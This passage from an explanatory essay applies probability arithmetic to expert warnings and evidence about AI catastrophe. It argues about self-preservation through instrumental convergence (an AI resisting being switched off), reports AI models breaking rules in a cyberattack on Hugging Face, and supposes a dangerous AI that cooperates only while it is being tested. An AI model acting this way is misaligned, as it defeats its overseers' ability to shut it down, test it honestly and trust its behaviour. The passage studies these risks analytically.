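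It also matters whether experts reached their opinions separately. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 2% estimate to 15.5%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 5.8%, its level after the first warning.

#### Does a smaller number change anything?

Discounting a warning may not change what people should do about it. Few people, for example, would board a plane with even a 0.7% chance of crashing. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it, and that well-qualified commentators on AI have forgotten this.

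Pinker replies to this kind of argument that false alarms can be disastrous too, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Both points are sound, and together they mean that the downsides of a precaution matter as much as the probability of the disaster. Responding to a 2% risk by testing a model for longer before releasing it has much smaller downsides than responding with a war.

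### What remains without the experts?

The 2% in these examples has to come from somewhere other than the experts. Someone who took it from a survey of AI researchers and then decided that those researchers were unreliable would need a new starting estimate. They could still base one on the arguments about AI and the observed behaviour of AI systems.

Pinker also makes arguments about AI itself. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. Humans evolved to have both, but people design AI and needn't give it any such desire. Safety researchers answer with instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with no desire for power would still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.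 That depends on how carefully companies behave and whether their tests work, which are mostly empirical questions.

Breaking the argument into steps can show which disagreements matter. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build AI far more capable than humans this century, a 30% chance that it would then have goals that conflict with ours, and a 10% chance that people would then fail to contain it. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Raising the last figure to 50% gives 12%. Someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong and why, without mentioning anyone's psychology. The calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a dictator with an obedient AI, so the total would be higher.

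Observed behaviour can change these numbers. If we think incidents such as the AI models' cyberattack on Hugging Face are twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually escape human control as in one where it won't, they should raise an estimate of 2% to 3.9%. A sceptic might say that badly designed software would cause such incidents about as often in either world, so they should barely change the estimate. The two sides could check whether the models understood that they were breaking rules, and whether more capable models break them more often.

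These incidents also weaken one of Agar and Vilaça's reasons for not worrying. They argued that a language model was very unlikely to learn America's nuclear launch codes, because the codes aren't in its training text. An AI that can break into computers doesn't need to find secrets in its training text, although military systems should be much harder to break into than a company's.

Good behaviour is evidence too, but only if a dangerous AI would probably have behaved differently. ChatGPT not trying to take over the world in 2022 is weak evidence, because even the most worried researchers had not expected such a weak system to try. It would be more reassuring if a far more capable AI repeatedly let people switch it off when it had the means to resist. If this had a 90% chance of happening with a safe AI and a 30% chance with a dangerous one, seeing it would lower our estimate from 2% to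 0.7%, as much as the reassuring expert did. But a dangerous AI that realised it was being tested might cooperate until the test was over. If that raised the 30% to 90%, the result would not change our estimate.
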